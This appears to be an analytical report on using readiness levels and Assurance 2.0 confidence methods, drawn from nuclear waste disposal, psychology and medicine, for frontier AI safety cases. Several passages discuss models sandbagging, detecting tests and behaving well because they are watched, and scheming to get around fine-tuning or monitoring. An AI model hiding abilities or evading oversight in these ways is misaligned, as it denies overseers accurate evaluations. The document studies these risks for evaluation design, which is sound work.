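Nuclear Waste Services, which has since taken over the project, still directs readers of its research page to the 2020 plan. The regulators' 2024–25 report lists a research, development and demonstration plan among the documents they advised the company on. RWM used SRLs from its 2014 plan to its 2020 plan, so planners evidently found them workable. Nobody has been able to check whether knowledge rated at level 5 proves more reliable at a real site than knowledge rated at level 3, because the UK has no site.

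### Knowledge readiness levels

American researchers reached a similar idea by starting instead with the US Department of Energy's TRL procedure and changing the parts that did not fit a repository. Sevougian and MacKinnon (2017), of Sandia National Laboratories, presented the result at a conference on high-level waste.

Sevougian and MacKinnon first change how assessors choose what to rate. In the standard procedure, a part is critical if it matters to the project and is new. Everything about a repository is new, so they drop the novelty test and keep only items important to safety. Assessors start from a catalogue of features (such as a container), events (such as an earthquake) and processes (such as corrosion). They then ask whether each item could affect one of the repository's safety functions, which are to isolate the waste, contain it, and limit or delay any release.

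A catalogue can contain several hundred items. To shorten one, assessors in a Dutch programme asked whether any conceivable chain of cause and effect led from each item to damage to a safety function. Only 79 of the 340 items met this generous standard. For a possible US repository in salt, Sevougian and MacKinnon merged the catalogue into 48 broader issues and rated each one's importance as high, medium or low.

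The second change is a separate scale for knowledge about what happens after closure. It has nine Knowledge Readiness Levels (KRLs), which the table gives in shortened form.

| KRL | What the researchers have done |
|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported basic principles |
| 2 | Formulated a way to apply them |
| 3 | Begun experiments, analysis or simulations to test the idea |
| 4 | Studied the main processes together at reduced scale, in a generic or simulated environment |
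| 5 | Validated a reduced-scale version in a relevant environment, with a first formal analysis of uncertainty |
| 6 | Tested or simulated a large-scale version with all the processes interacting, over an appropriate timescale |
| 7 | Demonstrated a full-scale version, with more complete knowledge of the actual site |
| 8 | Completed the actual system and qualified it by test |
| 9 | Operated the actual system over the full range of expected conditions |

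Sevougian and MacKinnon considered levels 8 and 9 "probably not feasible" for the major parts of a closed repository. A repository only begins its long-term job once it is sealed, which is too late for the results to inform the decision to build it. Sevougian and MacKinnon would therefore require KRL 7 before the developer even applies for a licence, whereas the Department of Energy normally wants TRL 6 before it approves a project's scope and budget.

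The same object can have different TRL and KRL ratings. A waste container might be at TRL 9 for its use before closure, when workers handle and can inspect it, and at KRL 7 for what happens to it afterwards. OpenAI's activation classifiers could likewise have a high TRL as software and a low KRL for P2.

The scale has a weakness at level 6, where a computer simulation can replace a physical test because no physical test lasts long enough. The simulation is based on the researchers' ideas about which processes matter, so it can't reveal a process they have all overlooked. An assessor might therefore give level 6 to a thorough calculation from a mistaken theory as well as to well-tested knowledge.

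In case nine levels prove too fine, Sevougian and MacKinnon offer a simpler scale based on how well researchers can represent an issue in a safety assessment:

- 1: they lack an adequate representation of the issue, or the data for one
- 2: the representation may be defensible, but a more realistic one would help
- 3: the representation is defensible, but scientists and other interested parties do not widely share confidence in it
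- 4: the remaining work is to strengthen its technical basis
- 5: they understand the issue well, and more research would add little.

This scale is quicker to use, but its levels don't record which tests anyone has run. The rating also depends partly on who the assessor consults, because level 3 is based on how widely people share confidence. That would be a serious problem for AI safety, where researchers disagree about whether models will try to subvert safeguards at all. Level 5 can also mislead, because research can stop producing new results when scientists have run out of ideas as well as when they have understood the matter.

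Sevougian and MacKinnon also suggested assigning levels in a single pass, without the standard procedure's detailed yes-or-no questions, which they thought might be excessive here. This saves a lot of work but makes disagreements between assessors harder to trace. The scheme was still a proposal when they presented it, and they described the first assessment as yet to come.

### Where rock and AI models differ

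British regulators expect to oversee a repository for about 150 years from the start of construction. The rock will change little in that time, so a measurement from 2030 should still be useful in 2060, and RWM can sensibly spend a decade raising one topic by two levels. Frontier AI developers replace their models within months, so if a team takes three years to reach SRL 5 for one model, the safety case will by then concern a different one.

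Waste agencies have a milder version of this problem when they change sites, which is like applying an evaluation method to a new model. Swedish and Finnish engineers have tested container-placing machines at full scale in their underground laboratories, but Sevougian and MacKinnon warn that the machines do not automatically keep their TRL at another country's repository.

RWM separates generic research, which scientists can do before anyone chooses a site, from research at the site itself. AI developers could divide their work the same way. Findings about why tests understate ability might carry over from model to model, but developers would have to check that a method works on each new model. After a new release, P1 would drop back to the highest level that generic research can support until someone repeated the check. Even the generic findings could stop holding, because a more capable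 model may be able to defeat a test in ways no earlier model could.

Testing changes rock to some extent. Excavation damages the rock around a tunnel, and the Environment Agency wants to be sure that exploratory boreholes will not spoil a site. But geologists can measure such damage and allow for it. AI models pose a problem that rock does not, because a model that detects a test may behave well because it is being tested.

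Waste scientists can also check their substitutes against real materials. They can compare SimFuel with real spent fuel, and RWM studies natural and archaeological analogues, which can show what happens to a material over centuries or longer. AI researchers have no such check on a model they trained to hide an ability. They would need confirmed cases of models that learned to hide abilities on their own, and those cases would never include a model that hid its abilities successfully.

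The SRLs are worded on the assumption that scientists can discover a small number of controlling processes. The processes that control how fuel dissolves are known from chemistry, but nobody has an equally settled account of what produces deceptive reasoning inside a model, so it might be hard to get P2 past level 2.

A sealed repository has to work without intervention, which is why Sevougian and MacKinnon want so much knowledge before construction. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor it, correct it and switch it off, so the developer might reasonably start with less knowledge. This holds only if the monitoring would detect a problem, and it no longer holds once the developer releases the model for download.

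Sevougian and MacKinnon note that repository safety cases have no formal scale for how much confidence they justify, and suggest that readiness levels could help provide one. The levels can provide only part of such a scale, because someone who learns that a claim is at KRL 7 knows how large the test was and how thoroughly the researchers studied the site, but not how likely the claim is to be false.

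## How assurance specialists state confidence in a claim

Confidence is how strongly the available evidence justifies believing a claim. Safety engineers who quantify it usually use a probability, so 0.9 means the assessor thinks the claim is nine times as likely to be true as false. Confidence differs from maturity, which is a property of methods and bodies of knowledge, and either can be high when the other is low.

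Running a system and counting its failures is about as mature as a test method can be, but even a sound method gives weak support to a claim that goes far beyond the data. Suppose a control system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and an engineer began with no opinion about its failure rate, treating every rate as equally likely. After *n* hours without failure, the chance of surviving another *m* hours is then *n*/(*n* + *m*). The system has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours and about a 9% chance of surviving the next 10,000.

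Suppose a team writes new supporting software on Monday, and on Tuesday a model uses it to break into a test machine and retrieve a hidden string. The team has used the software only once, so it is hardly past level 3 on NASA's scale. Yet the claim "this model can break into this machine" is close to certain, provided nobody leaked the string. If the model had failed, that result would have given almost no support to the claim that the model can't break in. A failure is informative only if P1 (the premise that our tests would have shown a dangerous capability) is true, and a team needs a mature method to establish P1.

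Some claims already contain a probability, such as "the chance of an AI-assisted attack costing over $1 billion is below 1% a year". An assessor's confidence in that claim is a separate figure, which might be 90%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, explain the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and whose forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20, or 95% of the time. The 95% describes how far to trust the forecast, and it would apply equally to a forecast of "a 30% chance of rain".

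### The four parts of Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, developed by Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI, is one of the most detailed methods for assessing confidence. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they assess confidence from four perspectives: logical soundness, a search for objections, probability and residual risks. They want the final justification to be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision.

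The assessor first checks the reasoning. Suppose a developer claims that it would notice a new kind of AI-assisted attack and take its model offline within seven days. It offers three supporting claims, taken from a worked example by Barrett and colleagues: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within another five, and they switch the model off within one more. These add up to seven days, but the conclusion follows only if there is no delay between stages, so the developer has to add that as a side-claim. With the side-claim, the step is deductive, and the assessor can judge it either valid or invalid.

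A test result can't logically entail a claim in this way, so the assessor has to weigh it. One measure Bloomfield and Rushby use is the logarithm of P(E | C) / P(E | not C), which compares how likely the evidence E is if the claim C is true with how likely it is if C is false. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) shows why they don't rely on the final probability alone, using an example whose numbers they say are made up. Software that has passed its tests is 99.49% likely to be correct, but the starting assumptions already made it about 98.5% likely to be correct before testing. Correct software would pass 98.53% of the time and faulty software 33.07% of the time, so a pass is only about three times as likely if the software is correct, and it adds about one percentage point of confidence. When the assessors also require a specification that is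 easy to test against, the pass rate for faulty software falls to 13.33% and the ratio rises above seven.

If C is the claim that the model lacks the capability and E is a low score, then P1 is the claim that P(E | not C), the denominator of that ratio, is small, meaning that a capable model would rarely score low. A developer who was already 98% sure that a model was harmless can report 99% confidence after a test on which capable models would often score low, and the report will look the same as one based on an excellent test.

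The assessor also searches for defeaters, of which Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim directly (the last time staff had to switch a model off, they took a week). An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence (the log of the shutdown drill is incomplete). An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the inference from the evidence to the claim (the drill went well, but in a real emergency managers would be under pressure to keep the model running). Until a defeater is resolved, the claim it affects and every claim above it count as unsupported.

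People who want a case to succeed are bad at finding its defeaters. Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest three rounds of criticism, first by the team itself, then by colleagues from elsewhere in the organisation, and then by outsiders. They cite an external review of a missile defence system that discovered a risk of inadvertent launch. One participant said the reviewers found the risk partly because they had no wish to confirm that the system was safe.

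An older approach bases confidence on the count of defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, by Diemert, Shortt and Weber, describes this "Baconian probability", in which 6|8 means that a team has resolved six of the eight defeaters it knows about. Nobody has defined how much confidence each resolved defeater adds, so it isn't a probability in the ordinary sense. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for the method of that name, ties confidence to the severity of the defeaters as well as their number. That is an improvement, although someone still has to judge the severity.

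In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby assign probabilities only after the case has passed the logical check and the team has dealt with its defeaters. Assessors or subject experts estimate the probability of each claim at the bottom of the argument, then combine the estimates step by step up to the top. Developers can use the result to compare two arguments, find the weakest part of one, or decide how much effort a less critical system deserves. Bloomfield and Rushby did not intend the number to replace the logical check.

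Some doubts will remain, and the team has to record them and accept them deliberately. For example, a system that tolerates two faults might encounter three. Bloomfield and Rushby call a residual doubt significant if it poses too much risk by itself. The team can't accept a significant doubt and must treat it as a defeater. Minor doubts are individually tolerable but can add up, so ten unresolved warnings from a code checker might be acceptable but a hundred might not be. Negligible doubts pose an acceptable risk even in large numbers. The evaluator finishes with a signed judgement, the "sentencing statement", which explains the decision and the doubts considered.

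AI developers may struggle with the most basic part of the method, which is having reasons why a system is safe. A safety case sets out these reasons, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that it can't create them. Engineers normally supply them through the design. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that finding them afterwards may be infeasible for systems that use machine learning, because these systems lack the structure and design that could provide them.

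### Combining probabilities

Suppose a conclusion is true only if four premises are all true, and an assessor gives each premise a probability of 0.95. If the premises are independent, so that learning whether one is true doesn't change the probability of the others, the chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81.

Premises are often not independent, but the assessor can still calculate a minimum probability for the conclusion. Each of the four premises has a 0.05 chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is highest when no two are ever false together, and is then 4 × 0.05 = 0.20. The conclusion therefore has a probability of at least 0.80, however the premises depend on each other. Bloomfield and Rushby call this rule the sum of doubts. It does not require independence, although Barrett and colleagues list that among its assumptions.

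If an argument depends on twenty independent premises, each with a 0.95 chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. If the premises can only fail together, from a single cause, the chance is 0.95. The minimum guaranteed however the premises are related is 0, because the doubts add up to 20 × 0.05 = 1. Someone who knows only the twenty numbers can't tell which of these results is closest. To guarantee 0.95 for the whole argument, the assessor would need 0.9975 for every premise.

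Until recently, Bloomfield and Rushby recommended multiplication and the sum of doubts for general use. They withdrew that advice in their 2025 report because both rules nearly always give a very low figure for the top claim, and that figure depends little on the structure of the argument. They now choose a rule according to how the lower claims support the conclusion. The table gives their results for three claims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

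| How the three claims support the conclusion | Rule | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and the dependence between them is unknown | Subtract the sum of the doubts from 1 | At least 0.55 |
| All must hold, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.61 |
| All must hold, and each builds on the one before (with 0.89 and 0.95 for the second and third, given the earlier ones) | Multiply the conditional confidences | 0.76 |
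| Each covers an equal and separate share of the possible situations | Take the average | 0.85 |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, and their doubts overlap completely | Take the highest | 0.90 |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, and their doubts are independent | Multiply the doubts and subtract from 1 | 0.997 |

The remaining doubt ranges from 45% to 0.3%, a factor of 150, depending on how the assessor thinks the claims fit together. The last row is the most tempting for a developer and the easiest to misuse. Suppose two teams separately test a model, and each is 90% confident that it would have found a dangerous capability. Multiplying their doubts leaves 1% doubt, or 99% confidence. But if 8 of each team's 10 points of doubt come from the possibility that the model is sandbagging, which would fool both teams, the true confidence is about 92%, because the second test does little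 to reduce that doubt.

Bloomfield and Rushby guard against this by adding a side-claim that the two lines of support are diverse. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code and static analysis (checking the code without running it) gives 90%, for a combined 99.5%. They then multiply by 90% confidence in the side-claim and get about 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone, although static analysis can't have made the testing worse. The rule in effect treats a failure of diversity as the loss of all support, even though the developer would still have the stronger of the two results.

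### A trial on the cyber template

In February 2025, before the new rules existed, Barrett and colleagues in a taskforce run by Arcadia Impact applied Assurance 2.0 to the cyber inability template. They concentrated on the branch about novel attacks and filled it in with hypothetical details, including the seven-day shutdown claim. The fragment needs seven probabilities: one for each of the three stages given its evidence, one for the side-claim to each of those inferences, and one for the side-claim that the stages follow without delay.

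In the illustration, the seven inputs have assumed confidence values between 0.6 and 0.9. Multiplying these values gives a confidence of about 0.17 in the seven-day claim, while the sum-of-doubts method gives 0. Reaching 95% confidence in the claim would require about 99.3% confidence in each input. The full safety case is much larger than this fragment, and 95% might not be enough for a serious danger.

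Bloomfield and Rushby later reworked the example and decided that multiplication had been the right rule, because each stage depends on the success of the previous one and the subclaims already account for this. Leaving out the final side-claim, they got 22%. The argument is therefore still weak under the improved method, because the shutdown plan has three uncertain stages and all of them have to work.

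Barrett and colleagues tried to get the inputs through a Delphi procedure, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and estimate again. They lacked the time and access to recruit human experts, so they used 50 instances of a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and gave them 40 different roles, such as futurist or macroeconomist. The rounds stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final average gave more weight to instances whose answers had varied less from round to round, which favours those that failed to revise a poor estimate as well as those that started with a good one.

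To check the procedure, they ran it on 100 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The model's probabilities were better calibrated than the site's own, meaning they were closer to how often the events happened. They then asked the model how likely each of eight defeaters in the cyber template was to be "sustained", or confirmed on investigation. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning. The standard deviations over ten runs were only 4 to 7 percentage points.

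Such consistency shows that the procedure is repeatable, which helps when an outsider has to check a developer's numbers, but it doesn't show that the numbers are right. Fifty instances of one model share the same training and so probably many of the same mistakes. The success on Metaculus is also hard to transfer, because those questions have definite outcomes, while a 71% estimate that "cyber risks may outpace monitoring" is hard to score. The 19% for scheming came from a model whose knowledge ended in October 2023, and a reader who took "plus or minus 5 points" as its margin of error would be badly misled. Barrett and colleagues expected developers to use human experts for now, perhaps with help from models.

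They had other difficulties with Assurance 2.0. It doesn't specify how weighty the evidence or how high the final confidence must be, and no standard for frontier AI does either. It requires a risk assessment for each residual doubt, but a doubt about whether monitoring would catch a novel attack is hard to assess when nobody can describe the attack. They also noticed that adding an uncertain premise always lowers the result under both of the old rules, so a more thorough safety case can score worse than a careless one.

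Their method for ranking defeaters avoids some of these problems because it needs only comparisons. A team starts with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, then takes those that would force the largest changes to the system or the argument. It scores the rest by the formula

(probability × weight + impact × weight) / (effort × weight),

where probability is the chance that the defeater is sustained, impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the team refuted it, and effort is a subjective rating from 0 to 1. Each of the three has its own weight.

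Barrett and colleagues score two defeaters by adding probability to impact and dividing by effort, with all weights set to 1. Evidence that novel attacks can go undetected for weeks scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38. Evidence that managers might ignore the shutdown protocol scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85, so the team should investigate detection first. That order seems sensible, but the impact terms are so small that they barely affect the scores. A defeater with a probability of 0.85, the same effort of 0.6 and no impact would score 1.42 and rank first. Barrett and colleagues recommend checking how sensitive the ranking is to the weights, but multiplying probability by impact would deal with this case more directly.

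They concluded that the absolute figures deserve little trust, that the method is most useful for comparisons and "what if" questions, and that producing the figures improves the safety case anyway. Arcadia Impact has since used the same method to review Google DeepMind's tests for dangerous capabilities, according to Rushby's page on Assurance 2.0.

### The case against numbers

Many people who write safety cases doubt that numerical estimates of confidence are worth having. Of the 19 practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed, 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods, five were unclear or had no opinion, and one was positive, according to Barrett and colleagues. Some doubted that anyone could reduce qualitative evidence to a single number without losing important information.

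Graydon and Holloway made the most detailed case against the existing techniques in 2017. Of the twelve they examined, five used Bayesian networks (diagrams of how probabilities depend on each other), six used theories of evidence that treat ignorance separately from disbelief, and one used weighted averages. Their main complaint, as Barrett and colleagues summarise it, is that proponents usually illustrated a technique with an example and did not test it in a controlled experiment or against historical cases. Graydon and Holloway also changed the inputs in the proponents' own examples and examined the results.

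One of these examples, which Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce, is an argument that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. With 85% confidence that the list was complete, the original technique gave 89.460% confidence in safety. Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the list's completeness to 0.01%, meaning that an assessor would be almost certain it was incomplete, but confidence in safety fell only to 86.404%.

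Bloomfield and Rushby answer that their method gives sensible results here. They multiply by confidence in the list, so the figure for safety is 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and 0.009% when it is 0.01%. They add that they would never reach the second calculation, because nobody could accept a side-claim with a probability of 0.01% as true, so the case would fail the logical check.

Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing about averages. Graydon and Holloway imagine two claims with confidences of 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. Splitting the first claim into ten smaller ones, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%, although the weak claim hasn't improved. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived, since a tenth of a test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole, and the logical check should catch any very weak claim. But the check catches only claims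 that the assessor won't accept as true, and Assurance 2.0 doesn't set the confidence needed for acceptance. An assessor might well accept a claim at 80%. Averaged with nineteen claims at 99%, it gives 98%, but if the conclusion needs all twenty to be true, its probability can't exceed 80%.

Averaging is correct when exactly one of several situations will occur and each claim covers one of them. A released model will face both conventional and novel attacks in the same year, so a developer would be wrong to average its confidence over the two branches of the cyber template. Averaging readiness levels raises a similar problem.

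Whatever the technique, stating confidence as a number can also reveal disagreement that words hide. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people interpreted "fair chance" differently and the misunderstanding contributed to the failure. A percentage would have shown the planners that they disagreed. Bloomfield and Rushby balance this with the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates even though engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather.

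The replies to individual counterexamples do not answer Graydon and Holloway's main complaint. Bloomfield and Rushby defend their new rules with probability theory and worked examples, but nobody has yet shown that safety cases with higher calculated confidence turn out to be right more often. Testing this for very safe systems would need many cases and a long wait.

### Reasons that come before the final tests

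A safety case might also deserve little confidence because it relies on the wrong kind of evidence, however carefully someone adds up the doubts. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), of the University of York, make this criticism of frontier AI safety cases in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They come from the safety engineering tradition that AI researchers have borrowed from.

In that tradition, engineers begin a safety case when development starts and maintain it until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases concentrate on deployment and rest on testers having found nothing wrong with the model. They write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not because test planes didn't crash. They also warn of "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a formality for approving a decision already made.

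They also fault the cyber template because its claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks rests directly on evidence, without an argument for why the evidence is enough. The template already listed some relevant doubts as defeaters, such as that cyber risks may outpace monitoring. But when Barrett and colleagues expanded this branch into a possible argument, the seven-day shutdown claim alone needed seven probabilities. Without the argument, a reader can't tell how many things have to be true for the claim to hold.

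Evidence from development would be especially valuable for P1. If a developer could show that nothing in training taught a model a dangerous skill, this would support the same conclusion as a low test score but for a different reason, and sandbagging would be less likely to undermine both lines of evidence. Two teams running similar tests would not provide this diversity.

AI developers seldom know what a training decision does to a model's behaviour as precisely as an aircraft engineer knows why a thicker part is stronger. Bloomfield and Rushby's warning about machine learning applies here too. Feakins and colleagues are right that developers should record and justify their decisions, but the records may add little confidence until researchers better understand the effects of those decisions. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal to require safety documentation before a training run continues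 would move some of the work to where Feakins and colleagues want it, but it doesn't explain how training decisions affect behaviour.

### When confidence changes

Suppose a laboratory reports 70% confidence in P1 in January and 85% in June. The rise is evidence of a narrowing gap if the testers have learned something new and the claim, the model and the assessment method have not changed. But confidence could also have risen because the laboratory limited the claim to one family of exercises, treated overlapping results as independent, or consulted different experts. If it used a language-model panel, an upgrade to the panel's model might also have raised the figure. An outsider can rule out these explanations only if the laboratory publishes the individual estimates, the rule for combining them and the reason for each change.

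The rise in confidence is also hard to interpret without a target. If the safety case needs 99% confidence in P1, doubt must fall to 1%. It has fallen from 30% to 15%, which is still fifteen times too high.

A fall is just as hard to interpret. The share of resolved defeaters drops when a team discovers new ones, just as a count of finished checks does. A team's calculated confidence may also drop when it replaces a vague premise with three explicit ones, because the doubts are now visible. Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier method let assessors raise the figure by hand to reward this rigour, but Barrett and colleagues point out that these adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

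Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater should only restore the earlier level of confidence or raise it further. Probability theory suggests that confidence should end up somewhat above the original 80% if that figure already allowed for the chance that this objection, or an unknown one like it, was correct, because refuting the objection removes part of the 20% doubt. If the assessors had never allowed for such objections, 80% was too high to begin with, and they have no reason to return to it.

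Confidence also differs from maturity in how a laboratory can plan for it. A manager can reasonably schedule a method to move from level 4 to level 5 by next year, because that depends on doing the work. But she can't schedule her confidence in P1 to rise from 70% to 95%, because if she already expected the evidence to bring her to 95%, she should be 95% confident today.

She can plan an experiment that will move her confidence in P1 a long way up or down. The testers might train copies of the model to hide a skill and see whether their method recovers it. Suppose that success would raise her confidence to 95% and failure would lower it to 20%. Her present 70% then implies that she gives success a two-thirds chance, since ⅔ × 95% + ⅓ × 20% = 70%. If the method fails to recover the skill, she will know much more about P1 than she did in January, but further evidence of the same kind won't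 close the gap. The laboratory will have to improve the test or rebuild the safety case without P1.

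## What makes a level meaningful rather than arbitrary

A laboratory might say that its evidence for P1, the premise that its tests would have shown a dangerous capability, has reached level 5 on some scale. A sceptic who calls that level arbitrary might mean any of four things, and each would take different evidence to refute.

| Complaint | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| The cut-offs have no reason behind them | For each boundary, someone names a mistake that evidence below the boundary leaves open and evidence above it rules out |
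| Assessors disagree | Separate assessors working from the same file choose the same level much more often than chance would produce |
| The level predicts nothing | Assessors rate claims first, and the claims with higher ratings later turn out to be right more often |
| No decision depends on the level | Someone can point to a decision that would have gone the other way at a different level, under a rule written beforehand |

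A cut-off can be partly a convention and still have a reason. Nobody can say why a speed limit should be 30 miles an hour and not 31, but faster cars kill more pedestrians, so it makes sense to have a limit somewhere. NASA's boundary between levels 4 and 5 has a more specific reason: a part that works on a bench can fail in a vacuum.

Agreement between assessors should be compared with the agreement expected by chance. If two assessors each call 90% of cases "low" at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Statisticians therefore use measures that equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when two ratings of the same case are no more alike than ratings of different cases.

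A level must predict something to be meaningful. It isn't enough that people agree on how to assign it or that a decision depends on it. Any two astrologers will assign the same star sign to someone born on 3 May, and an employer could decide to hire only Tauruses, but star signs don't predict who will do the job well. In a safety case, a level that determines approval but predicts nothing is worse than no level, because people will act on it.

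Prediction is the most valuable of the four properties and the hardest to check. The studies of technology readiness levels, for example, measured cost and delay rather than safety.

### Evidence readiness levels in psychology

In 2020, while psychologists were offering governments advice on COVID-19, Hans IJzerman and a team of mostly psychologists warned that much of their field's research might not be ready for such use. They proposed nine evidence readiness levels (ERLs), modelled on NASA's scale. Researchers do the following work at each level.

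1. Define the problem with the people who would carry out the intervention.
2. Consult people in the target setting about how local conditions might change the result.
3. Review the existing studies systematically and check them for publication bias.
4. Find out whether the measures and materials are valid in the target setting.
5. Weigh the possible benefits and harms with local experts.
6. Estimate the effect in a pilot sample.
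7. Test how much the effect varies across settings where little is at stake.
8. Do the same where more is at stake.
9. Apply the finding in the real setting or crisis, and keep evaluating it.

The team was cautious partly because most participants in psychology studies are students in rich Western countries. Many published estimates are also so imprecise that they barely rule out a trivially small effect, and researchers seldom check their questionnaires against behaviour or repeat each other's studies. The team compared this with the early years of genetics, when a study with samples from 52 patients drew wide interest to one gene's role in depression, but later studies failed to replicate the result. Geneticists responded by pooling their samples, which now sometimes include more than a million people.

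The team also wanted a number because people tend to drop words like "may" and "could" in public discussion. An official who hears that advice is at level 3, however, knows that it is an educated guess.

Critics objected to the comparison with rockets in their replies. *On the alleged unsuitability of behavioural science for fighting COVID-19*, by the head of a team that does behavioural research for governments, points out that NASA can delay a launch until it is extremely confident, but policymakers in a crisis have to act. Their decisions also depend on values and on what the public will accept. In the writer's 15 years of experience, officials ask whether there is time and money to gather any evidence, and even the best officials don't want that evidence rated on a nine-point scale.

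Białek, Kowal and a colleague argue in *Behavioural science is not good enough for building rockets* that behavioural science should be judged against what officials would do without it. A government will try to persuade people to wear masks whether or not psychologists help, so a campaign based on weak studies only has to work better than one based on a minister's intuition. They add that weakly supported interventions usually have no effect rather than a harmful one. In a set of 194 replications, significant results in the original direction outnumbered those in the opposite direction by 25 to 1.

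That ratio covers only the effects that the studies measured, so it leaves out side effects and the benefits lost by choosing the wrong policy. Forscher, Vazire and Anvari, who helped to devise the ERLs, note in *To create social good, psychology needs credible evidence* that policymakers have limited money, staff and attention, so one policy can crowd out a better one. A useless persuasion campaign does no more harm than another useless campaign, but the government might have spent the money on masks instead.

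Most of these objections are to a rule that nobody should act on evidence below some high level, which is only one use of the scale, and they don't show that the levels are arbitrary. An official who has to decide tonight can act on level 3 evidence, and knowing the level gives her a reason to monitor the results and be ready to change course. The remark that officials have no use for nine levels does count against the scale itself, because it implies that no decision would depend on whether a finding was at level 5 or 6. The remark reflects one person's experience, though that person works with the intended users.

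Whether the rocket comparison suits AI depends on who is deciding. A developer that has not yet released a model is in NASA's position because it can wait. A government dealing with a model that anyone can already download is in the pandemic official's position.

Most of the levels describe work rather than results, which is a more serious fault that the critics missed. A team could test an effect in twenty settings, find that it disappears in half of them, and still have done the work of level 7. The order of the levels is also hard to justify. A finding that thirty laboratories have replicated has not reached level 1 if nobody has consulted the people who would use it. Researchers are also supposed to weigh benefits and harms at level 5, before they have a pilot estimate of the effect at level 6. Forscher and colleagues concede that the steps are not exhaustive and won't fit every branch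 of psychology.

Neither side in this dispute offered evidence on whether two psychologists would give the same finding the same level, or whether findings at level 7 work better in practice than findings at level 3. Researchers have tested both for a scale used in medicine.

### How GRADE ratings hold up

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is the most widely used system for rating evidence in healthcare. According to *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence*, more than 65 international organisations have adopted it.

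Reviewers use GRADE to rate all the evidence on one outcome of one treatment as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high, and observational studies start at low. Reviewers lower the rating for any of five problems: flaws in how researchers ran the studies, conflicting results, imprecise estimates, evidence from patients or treatments that differ from those in question, and signs that some results went unpublished. They can raise the rating of observational studies if the effect is very large, if larger doses produce larger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

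Suppose reviewers are rating the evidence from five randomised trials of a migraine drug in young men. The rating starts at high. The patients knew which pill they were taking, so the reviewers lower it to moderate. The reviewers are writing guidance for older women, so they lower it again to low. *The Effectiveness of Therapeutic Exercise Interventions With Virtual Reality*, a review that uses this rating system, quotes the definition of "low", which is that the true effect "may be substantially different" from the estimate.

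GRADE addresses the complaint about cut-offs fairly well, because reviewers have to give a reason for each deduction and a critic can dispute that reason. Reviewers still have to judge how serious a flaw must be to lower the rating by one level.

Mustafa and colleagues tested how closely raters agree in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (2013). They asked 10 students of research methods and 15 members of the group that develops GRADE to rate the evidence on 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. The first column of figures shows agreement between two raters judging by impression.

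| Raters | By impression | With GRADE | With GRADE, three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| GRADE group members | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Without the written procedure, the specialists agreed with each other no more than the students did, so expertise alone did little to make ratings consistent. The procedure seems to have helped a lot, though some of the gain may have come from looking at the evidence a second time, since everyone rated by impression first. Agreement did not improve further when pairs of raters discussed a case and submitted a joint rating.

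Other raters have agreed less. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues, 2015) measured agreement of 0.56 among 13 professional reviewers, six of whom had used GRADE in five or fewer reviews. Meader, King and colleagues (2014) considered GRADE too complex to apply consistently without help, so they wrote a checklist for it, published in *A checklist designed to aid consistency and reproducibility of GRADE assessments*. The US Department of Energy similarly attaches detailed questions to each technology readiness level.

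### Whether high grades last

Gartlehner and colleagues also tested whether grades predict if an estimate will stay stable as trials accumulate, using trials that had already been done. They took 50 bodies of evidence that earlier reviewers had graded high, each with more than eight randomised trials, and wrote up the early trials as if the later ones did not exist. For one treatment, they might write up only the first four trials, and then only the first six. This produced 160 documents. Two reviewers graded each document without knowing the later results. The researchers then checked whether the early estimate had stayed stable, meaning that its statistical significance had not changed and its size was similar to that of the final estimate.

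In an earlier survey, 208 experts said they expected at least 86% of high-graded estimates to stay stable, and at most 33% of those in the lowest grade, which this version of GRADE calls "insufficient". Using the strictest of three definitions of stability, Gartlehner and colleagues found that 71% of high-graded estimates and 54% of insufficient ones stayed stable. That is a gap of 17 percentage points between the top and bottom grades, compared with the gap of at least 53 that the experts had expected.

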